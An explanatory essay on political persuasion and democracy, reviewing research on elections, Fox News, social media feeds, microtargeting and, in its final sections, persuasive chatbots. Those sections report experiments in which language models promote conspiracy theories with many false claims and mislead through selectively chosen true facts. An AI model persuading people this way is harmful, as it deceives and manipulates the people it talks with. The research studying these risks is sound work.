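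Schumpeter redefined democracy as a method of choosing leaders, in which politicians acquire the power to decide by competing for people's votes. A country can meet this definition even if its parties manufacture every opinion its voters hold. But the definition includes no reason to want democracy. Schumpeter also thought the method would work well only under certain conditions. Voters had to be intelligent and moral enough to resist crooks and cranks, for example, so he still relied on much of the voter competence that his definition leaves out.

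In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, instead of asking who should rule. He described democracies as governments that people can get rid of without bloodshed. Voters do not need to know which policies are best, or have a common will, to remove a government.

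William Riker, a political scientist, came to a similar position by way of mathematics. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that even perfectly rational voters may have no common will for an election to discover. Suppose that three voters rank three options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

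Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another. If they choose between A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they begin with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The person who sets the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner without changing anyone's mind. Riker concluded that elections cannot reliably express what the people want, and that democracy provides only "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto."

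Even a random veto limits how long rulers stay in power. Suppose voters are so confused that each election is a coin toss. A tyrannical ruler has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of surviving four elections in a row. Good rulers lose office just as quickly, and nobody has a reason to govern well, but few rulers stay in power for long. If the ruler can instead steer enough voters to have a 90% chance of winning each election, the chance of surviving four rises to about 66%. Popper's and Riker's defence can therefore hold even when voters know nothing, and even when they are manipulated, if the opposition is as good at manipulation as the government. It fails when those in power are much better at it than their challengers.

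### What voters punish

Elections would do more than limit a ruler's time in office if voters removed bad governments more often than good ones. Voters could do this without following policy, just by noticing whether life had got better. But the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters punish governments for things no government controls.

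Achen and Bartels's most famous example is a series of four fatal shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916. President Woodrow Wilson, who was not responsible for the attacks, was seeking re-election that November. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced his vote share in the state's beach counties by about 3 percentage points.

The evidence for this is weak. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, Fowler and Hall (2017) collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012, and compared votes in the affected counties with votes elsewhere in the same state. On average, the president's party lost half a point after an attack, which could easily have been chance. They then applied Achen and Bartels's method to nearly 600 cases in which a state had held an election without any shark attack. In 32% of them, it produced an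 effect at least as large as the one in New Jersey. Coastal counties often swing differently from inland ones, and the 1916 attacks may just have coincided with such a swing. Achen and Bartels (2018) stood by their conclusion and replied that Fowler and Hall had made historical and statistical mistakes of their own. Still, if voters' reasoning had a general flaw, it should show up in more than one election.

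Even if the effect were real, it might not show that voters are irrational. Fowler and Hall cite an argument by Scott Ashworth and colleagues that a disaster can reveal how well a government prepares for the unexpected, so a sensible voter might learn from it.

Achen and Bartels also argue that voters have short memories. In Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016), Achen says that voters tend to look back over only the past six months or a year. Suppose incomes rise by 2% a year for three years and then fall by 1% in the fourth. People are about 5% better off over the term, but voters who remember only the last year will punish the government. If incomes instead fall by 1% a year for three years and rise by 3% in the fourth, people end up no better off than they started, but the same voters will reward the government. Short memories matter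 more for manipulation than shark attacks, which hurt governments more or less at random. A government can plan around short memories without having to persuade anybody, for instance by holding back popular spending until an election year.

### When rival persuaders reveal the truth

Many of these defences rely on opposition. An equal push from the other side restores the miracle of aggregation, and an opposition that can make itself heard keeps the popular veto working. Rivalry between persuaders can also bring out the truth. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, who had earlier modelled a single prosecutor trying to persuade a judge, worked out when this happens in *Competition in Persuasion* (2017).

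Suppose a prosecutor wants a conviction and a defence lawyer wants an acquittal. The judge convicts if guilt seems at least 50% likely. Either lawyer can order further tests, including a conclusive one, but neither can fake or hide a result. If the evidence so far makes guilt 60% likely, the judge will convict, so the defence gains by ordering the conclusive test, which has a 40% chance of clearing the defendant. If the evidence makes guilt 30% likely, the judge will acquit, so the prosecutor gains by ordering the test, which has a 30% chance of proving guilt. Unless the judge is already certain, one side gains by revealing more. The only stable outcome is that the judge learns the truth, even though each lawyer cares only about the verdict.

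The result holds only if the persuaders have opposed interests, though they need not be honest. If two parties depend on the same donors, neither gains by explaining a tax break that those donors enjoy.

Each side must also be able to supply evidence the other leaves out. A poor opposition party may be unable to afford the investigation that would expose a minister. Microtargeting, in which a campaign uses data about individuals or small groups to choose which messages to send them, also makes this harder, because an opponent cannot answer a message it never sees.

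Finally, the judge in the model considers all the evidence and draws the right conclusions from it, so rivalry between persuaders cannot completely replace rational voters. Downs's voter has little reason to listen to both sides and may hear only the louder one. If one campaign moves uninformed voters 10 points towards the worse candidate and its rival moves them back 3, the net shift of 7 points is more than enough to reverse the 55 to 45 result.

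Peru in the 1990s shows how much a government may pay to be heard more than its opponents. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept careful records. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) and found that a typical bribe to a channel's owner was about a hundred times the size of a bribe to a politician. Montesinos had not bought Canal N, a small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and within about two months Fujimori's government had fallen.

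## How far media, campaigns and targeted messages move people

The four positions differ on several questions that evidence can help to answer. Harari expects persuaders to move large numbers of voters, while Mercier and Simon expect most attempts to fail. Akerlof and Shiller disagree with Sugden about how far sellers can steer shoppers and about what counts as manipulation. They call much of this steering manipulation, while he calls most of it ordinary commerce. Anyone who defends markets or elections by pointing to competition, opposition or regulation has to show that these protections work. Researchers know most about political persuasion, because campaigns have often let them randomise who hears a message.

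### What Fox News did to votes

The conservative channel Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996. Most of its viewers received it through local cable companies, which began carrying it in different years, even in neighbouring towns, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences in timing to compare how 9,256 towns voted in the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel than in towns without it. That came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, which would not matter in most elections, but in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

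To find out how persuasive the channel was for the people who watched it, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a persuasion rate, the share of exposed people not already convinced who change. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the general formula:

persuasion rate = (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) × 1 ÷ (1 − y0)

Here yT is the share of people in the group offered the message who do what the persuader wants, and yC is the same share in the comparison group. The shares of each group that actually receive the message are eT and eC, and y0 is the share of people who would do what the persuader wants without the message.

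In one of the Fox News calculations, the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.42 points and the share of residents who watched it by 12.71 points. The last part of the formula needs adjusting, because the Republican share is a share of votes and many residents did not vote. DellaVigna and Kaplan replace it with turnout squared, divided by the share of adults who voted Democratic. That is 0.56 × 0.56 ÷ 0.306, or about 1.02, so

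persuasion rate = 0.42 ÷ 12.71 × 1.02 = 3.4%

On this estimate, Fox News won over about one in thirty of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican.

The rate is much less certain than the gain in votes. Comparing towns within the same county, instead of the same congressional district, raises the rate to 8.3%. The district and county rates both count anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. Counting only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary attributes the same votes to a smaller audience, which raises the rates to 11.6% and 28.3% respectively. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* also shows that the usual formula often overstates the share of people whom a message changes. Some of the effect came from turnout, because the channel brought conservatives in Democratic districts to the polls as well as changing minds.

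The gain was probably real. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed its approximate size with new data, although DellaVigna and Kaplan had found no effect in an earlier draft of their paper. The towns that got Fox News had not been swinging towards the Republicans before the channel existed. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox barely covered, so viewers seem to have moved towards the party in general.

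DellaVigna and Kaplan found no decline in Fox News's effect by 2004, although the effect should fade if voters are Bayesian and learn to discount a slanted channel. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as the audience increased and the channel became more conservative. Their model implies that without Fox News the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and about 6 points lower in 2008. The second figure deserves less confidence because it comes from simulating an America without the channel. They also estimate that Fox would have attracted more viewers if it had been more centrist, so it was not simply giving its audience what they wanted.

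### Media with few rivals

Fox News competed with other channels, and its effect was smaller in towns with more of them. German radio in the early 1930s had no such competition, because the state controlled it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with good and bad reception. While Weimar governments kept the Nazis off the air, the party's vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933 and took over the broadcasts, and by the election five weeks later radio was helping the Nazis win votes.

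Nazi radio broadcasts later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews, but mainly in places with a long history of antisemitism. They backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. Mercier would expect this, since the radio worked best on people who were already inclined to agree. Although Nazi propaganda failed to convert most Germans, the radio still did harm by changing how people voted and whom they reported to the authorities.

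Censorship works by keeping rival sources out. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can get round it. They followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free software that opened blocked foreign websites. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news. Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some students to read the foreign press, using newsletters and quizzes that paid them for finding answers there. Those students kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned about events the government had censored, and became more pessimistic about China's economy and less trusting of its government. They told their roommates only a little of what they learned.

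The students' beliefs changed fairly easily once they read the news, but removing the block did not make them read it. Competition between sources may therefore not correct manipulation by itself, because people who have never seen what a source offers may not know that they want it.

*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes a similar experiment that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran in a country without censorship. They recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and paid about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch the more liberal CNN instead. The viewers had been watching about 14 hours of Fox in prime time each week, and the journalism magazine CJR (2022) reports that 92% of them called themselves Republicans. During four weeks in September 2020, the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, and the researchers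 quizzed them to check that they were watching.

Three days after the payments ended, the group was more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. They rated Donald Trump and other Republicans lower, and were more likely to agree that Fox would not cover it if Trump made a mistake. But they did not rate Joe Biden higher, and their views on race, climate change and policing barely changed. Two months later most had gone back to Fox, and the changes had nearly disappeared.

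Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel leaves out facts that would hurt its side. During the pandemic, for example, Fox told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in America than in other countries. Such filtering can mislead even viewers who reason well, as Downs pointed out. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, also stresses that participants learned new facts. The result counts against the view that partisans reject whatever the other side tells them. However, it comes from people who had agreed to watch a different channel, and few Fox viewers would have watched so much CNN without being paid.

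### Campaigns close to an election

Voters spend much less time with campaign messages than with a favourite news channel. DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount that in the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues interviewed the same voters repeatedly during a presidential campaign and found that most ended it more convinced of their initial views. Later researchers disputed the conclusion that campaigns have "minimal effects", partly because interviews alone cannot show what people would have thought without the campaign.

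In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) examined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. They pooled the 40 earlier experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Letters, phone calls, visits and advertisements in the two months before a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. Allowing for chance, the effect could plausibly have been as large as one voter in 175.

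Other explanations for the result seem unlikely. The experiments randomised individual voters or small areas, so a rival campaign could not have cancelled the effect by responding only to the people who had been contacted. The messages also reached voters. In their own experiments, Kalla and Broockman worked with a group whose skilled canvassers talked to voters face to face. In a Philadelphia mayoral primary, the same group's visits had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later.

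Advertisements have similarly small effects even when researchers make sure that people see them. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, 34,000 people saw either a car insurance advertisement or one or two of 49 real political advertisements. The political advertisements moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect on voting intentions could have been chance.

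An average can hide large effects that cancel out, such as when an attack wins over independents but angers the other party's supporters. Coppock and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, as did people inside and outside battleground states. A few experiments produced large effects in one direction or the other, but only about as many as would be expected by chance. If journals had published only those, readers might have concluded that political advertising was powerful but unpredictable.

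Getting supporters to vote is easier. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate of the 1998 canvassing in New Haven at 15.6%, so it brought out almost one in six of the people it reached who would otherwise have stayed home. The rate for printed mailers with the same content was only 1%.

Kalla and Broockman also limit their estimate of zero to the effect of contacting voters and advertising to them, given the candidates and the news coverage. A candidate who adopts a more popular position, or attracts weeks of favourable coverage, may gain far more. The estimate applies only to general elections. In votes on ballot measures, where people decide directly on a law and often have no party label to guide them, campaign contact moved the result by about 3 points.

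### Changing what people see on social media

Social media combine the long exposure of a news channel with advertisements and posts chosen for each user. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised Facebook and Instagram advertisements across voting precincts in the 2018 American midterm elections. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times but had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

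During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of replacing the usual algorithm-ranked feed with posts in chronological order. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part for three months. Those who got the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political material, but the researchers detected no change in their political knowledge, their views on issues or their hostility to the other party. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with some 23,000 users in which cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a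 third also produced no measurable change in attitudes.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks. This also had no detectable effect on turnout or on how users felt about the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to each party's own supporters, often to ask for money, so the campaigns were mostly not trying to convert opponents.

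Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook for the last six weeks of the campaign. Those who left took part in politics less, and most of the drop was in online activity. They may also have been a little less likely to vote for Trump, but that effect did not meet the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

Some critics doubt that the Meta experiments reflect the platforms in normal times. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the company had introduced emergency measures around the election which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have carried less of it than usual. Most participants had also used the platforms for years, and changing their feed for three months cannot show how that earlier use had affected them.

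Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found larger effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several topics, including the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. They did not change party or feel more hostile to the other side.

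Turning the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so their feeds did not return to what they had been. If the same thing happens on Facebook, an experiment that turns off its algorithm for three months would miss much of what the algorithm had already done. The X experiment is therefore a reason not to treat the Meta results as proof that feeds are harmless.

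In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) describe a browser extension they wrote to reorder X feeds without needing the platform's permission. During the 2024 campaign, it moved posts expressing hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic measures, up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers as they browsed. Within ten days, feelings towards the other party had become about 2 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who saw fewer such posts, and about 2 points colder among those who saw more. The change was small, but it took little time, and the extension wrote no posts and used no information about the volunteers' personalities.

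### Whether targeting adds much

Microtargeting can help only if different people respond to different messages. Suppose one advertisement moves young voters by 3 points and old voters by 1, another does the reverse, and the two groups are the same size. Showing everyone the same advertisement gains 2 points overall, and showing each group the one that moves it more gains 3. If both advertisements move everybody by 2 points, targeting gains nothing. The uniform responses that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found therefore weaken the case for microtargeting.

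Cambridge Analytica confidently claimed that it could use psychological profiles to influence voters, and it worked for Trump's campaign in 2016. It obtained data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles, mostly through a personality quiz that also collected information about the quiz-takers' friends. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office seized the company's files and reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard ones using widely available software. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and some of its staff worried that its marketing exaggerated what it could do. Its executives had conceded to The New York Times in 2017 that they had not used psychological profiles in the Trump campaign.

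The investigators established a serious misuse of personal data. They did not measure whether the company changed any votes, and nobody else has produced good evidence that it did. This weakens Harari's use of recent elections as an early sign of hacking, although one firm's failure to hack voters in 2016 does not show that it cannot be done.

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from product advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook "likes" to pick out audiences that were probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, women saw an advertisement designed either for their audience's personality type or for the opposite type. Across the experiments, matching advertisements to the audience's personality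 raised clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%.

Those percentages start from a very low base. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one in 8,000. If the matched and mismatched audiences were equal in size, a 50% advantage would mean roughly 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10. That gain may be well worth having for a shop, but 5 extra votes per 100,000 people would rarely matter to a political campaign.

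Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) doubt that the matching caused even this difference. Facebook's delivery system aims each advertisement at the users most likely to respond to it, not at random members of the audience, so the extraverts who saw the matched advertisement may have differed from those who saw the other. Matz and colleagues replied that the system was very unlikely to explain their results, because the advantage depended on the combination of audience and message. Their reply makes the conclusion more plausible, but without random assignment it remains uncertain.

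Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used random assignment in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They first tested many messages about a policy on a sample of Americans and used a computer model to learn which worked best for whom. They then compared targeted messages with simpler strategies, such as giving everyone the message that had done best overall. Targeting moved opinion at least 70% more on average. If a simpler strategy moved opinion by 2 points, for example, an advantage of that size would mean a shift of at least 3.4 points with targeting.

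The gain appeared mainly on one of the two policies Tappin and colleagues studied. More surprisingly, targeting by several characteristics was no better than targeting by one, so a campaign that knows only which party people support might do as well as one that also knows their age, income and personality. Harari's argument depends on persuaders gaining power as they learn more about each person, and the study showed no sign of that.

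Until recently, a campaign with thousands of profiles had to write the tailored messages itself, but language models can now write them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for individual participants using their personal and political details. In an experiment with 8,587 people, the messages changed opinions, but on average the tailored ones were not statistically significantly more persuasive than messages written without personal data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were hardly more persuasive than a single generic one.

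Two other groups reached more favourable conclusions about tailoring. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found a small advantage for political advertisements that matched people's openness to experience, including versions that an AI had rewritten to match. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that messages ChatGPT had tailored to personality or political outlook were more influential than untailored ones. Both relied largely on people's ratings of how persuasive a message was. Hackenburg and Margetts, like Argyle and colleagues, measured opinions on the issue itself, which matters more for elections because a message can feel well suited to someone without changing what they think. Whether personal details help more when a chatbot can use them during a conversation is a separate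 question.

Targeting seems to work best when a campaign has something new to tell a particular group. In one of the few general-election experiments with a clear effect, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson contacted Oregon voters who supported abortion rights and told them that a senator seeking re-election did not share their view. According to Kalla and Broockman's analysis, this moved the vote by about 4 points. The campaign had found these voters by surveying them individually, which is expensive and misses most people because they do not answer. The message may also have helped these voters act on their own values, which few people would call hacking.

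### Why the results differ

A news channel can move an election by several points while a visit from a canvasser does nothing measurable. Much of the difference comes from timing. Kalla and Broockman collected cases in which researchers had tested similar messages both early and late in a campaign. Two of them show the pattern, in percentage points:

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
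|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate election | 6 | 0 | −0.8 |

Only the early, immediate effects are large enough to rule out chance, and the late figure for Ohio comes from a weaker comparison without random assignment. Similarly, television advertisements for Governor Rick Perry of Texas moved voters by about 5 points many months before the election, but the effect was gone within a week. A survey experiment that measures opinions minutes after a message, outside a campaign, is therefore likely to find an effect that a campaign could not sustain until polling day.

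Decay matters less when a persuader can repeat the message. Suppose that a message moves opinion by 2 points and that half of any effect disappears each week. If it is sent once, eight weeks before an election, less than 0.01 points will remain on election day. If it is sent every week, the effect builds up towards 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 4 points. This assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first, which is probably too generous, since people get used to an argument. But it shows how a channel that people watch every evening can have a large effect even though each programme's influence soon fades. Broockman and Kalla similarly describe partisan channels as constantly replenishing their viewers' loyalties, and the views of the people they had paid to switch channels drifted back once those people returned to Fox.

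Campaigns also move voters less when the candidates are familiar. By the last weeks of a general election, most voters know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments, so they learn little from another leaflet. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers who worked with Kalla and Broockman left leaflets about two races. The leaflets raised support by about 9 points in the state Supreme Court race, where the candidates had no party labels, and by a statistically uncertain 3 or 4 points in the race for governor. Judges, primary candidates and obscure ballot measures are thus easier to promote than presidents, and the same may be true of the technical policies that Akerlof and Shiller worry about.

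Rival sources limit persuasion in a similar way. As Zaller's model predicts, one-sided messages persuade most when nothing opposes them, and governments that controlled German radio and China's internet could limit opposing messages. A democratic campaign rarely has such control over what the whole electorate hears. A channel or feed can come closer to it with its own audience if people use little else, even when other sources are available. The Beijing students had free access to foreign news but ignored it, and the Fox viewers could have watched CNN.

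## How far conversational AI moves people, in experiments and in ordinary use

Conversational AI, meaning chatbots built on large language models, can answer the particular objections of millions of voters at once, which a leaflet or a news programme cannot do. In experiments it has moved opinions much further than advertisements do, but in most of those experiments researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. People who use chatbots for their own purposes rarely bring up politics, so chatbots have far fewer chances to persuade them.

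### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported one of the largest studies of the subject in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025). In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers compared several factors that might make a chatbot more persuasive, including model size, extra training aimed at persuasion, the chatbot's instructions, and personal information about the user.

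Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. The most effective instruction told the model to fill its replies with facts and evidence. Giving the model personal information about participants added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement. This result, like the disappointing trials of AI-written messages tailored to individuals, is evidence against Harari's view of personal data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models had only what participants had told the researchers, while a commercial chatbot may be able to use months of conversations with its user.

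Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When they told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, for example, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A model may simply make more mistakes when it has to produce many claims, and false claims may not persuade better than true ones.

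In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates.

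Tadepalli describes these effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. But the 3.9 points are a shift on a rating scale, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump.

### The contest with human experts

Until recently, studies found AI about as persuasive as humans. Tadepalli cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found the two roughly equal on average, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February's *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content could match human-written content in experiments. By the summer, there was evidence that AI had become more persuasive than humans.

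*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a leading AI model or a human, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

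The researchers went to some trouble to find good human persuaders and to motivate them. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited the best to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat every group:

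| Human persuaders | Humans' effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. AI also reversed some opinions rather than only strengthening existing ones. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

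Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI, read its instructions, and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they were only slightly more persuasive, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI had replied almost instantly with 294 words. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

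Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Accuracy seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims, and whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

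The researchers changed the AI's speed and the length of its messages together, so they did not test the number of claims by itself. They also cannot say why more claims would persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, though a Bayesian would not if the source would have made the same claims anyway.

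In the fourth experiment, canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had once raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with an AI to persuade people to give that charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments replied, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people made a second decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

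Even so, 1.9 points is a lot to remain from one short conversation, given that the effect of Governor Perry's television advertisements in Texas disappeared within a week. That persistence also makes it less likely that participants were just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But all of them had volunteered for paid surveys and had talked by text with a stranger. A friend, a doctor or a doorstep canvasser might do better against AI than the human persuaders did.

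### Getting people to act

A campaign may care more about what people do than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign a petition, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

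In the second experiment, filling the conversation with facts was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective way to get people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the model could combine all the tactics on the researchers' list, such as appealing to emotion and helping people plan when and how to act. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

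Overall, the researchers found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signing petitions. They compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But the result resembles the evidence on campaigns, which find it easier to get supporters to the polls than to convert opponents. Experiments that measure only opinions may therefore underestimate what AI could do for a campaign with many sympathisers who rarely act. However, signing a petition is a small commitment, and the study did not measure voting.

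### Whether the truth has an advantage

If Mercier is right, people should be harder to persuade of false claims than true ones, because false claims tend to conflict with what they already know. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. One such theory was that the government controls behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft. The researchers fact-checked the theories from the first three experiments and rated 91% of them false.

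The results for six versions of the chatbot, on a 100-point scale of belief, were as follows:

| Chatbot | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
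| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the instruction to be truthful, the chatbots were about as good at increasing belief in the theories as at reducing it. Participants in the first experiment rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory. But GPT-5.2, which the researchers also tested, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to increase it.

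Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its ability to mislead people by about two-thirds. In roughly 15% of conversations it never tried to promote the theory, and participants in those conversations came to believe the theory less. In the rest it still had some success by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, so a fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find little to object to.

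Other results are more encouraging. In the first three experiments, participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a chatbot that corrected the false claims. They ended up believing the theory less than at the start, though a real deceiver would not arrange such a correction. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Among those who heard the case against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 points. Among those who heard the case for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and even that rise could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, since friends can see their posts.

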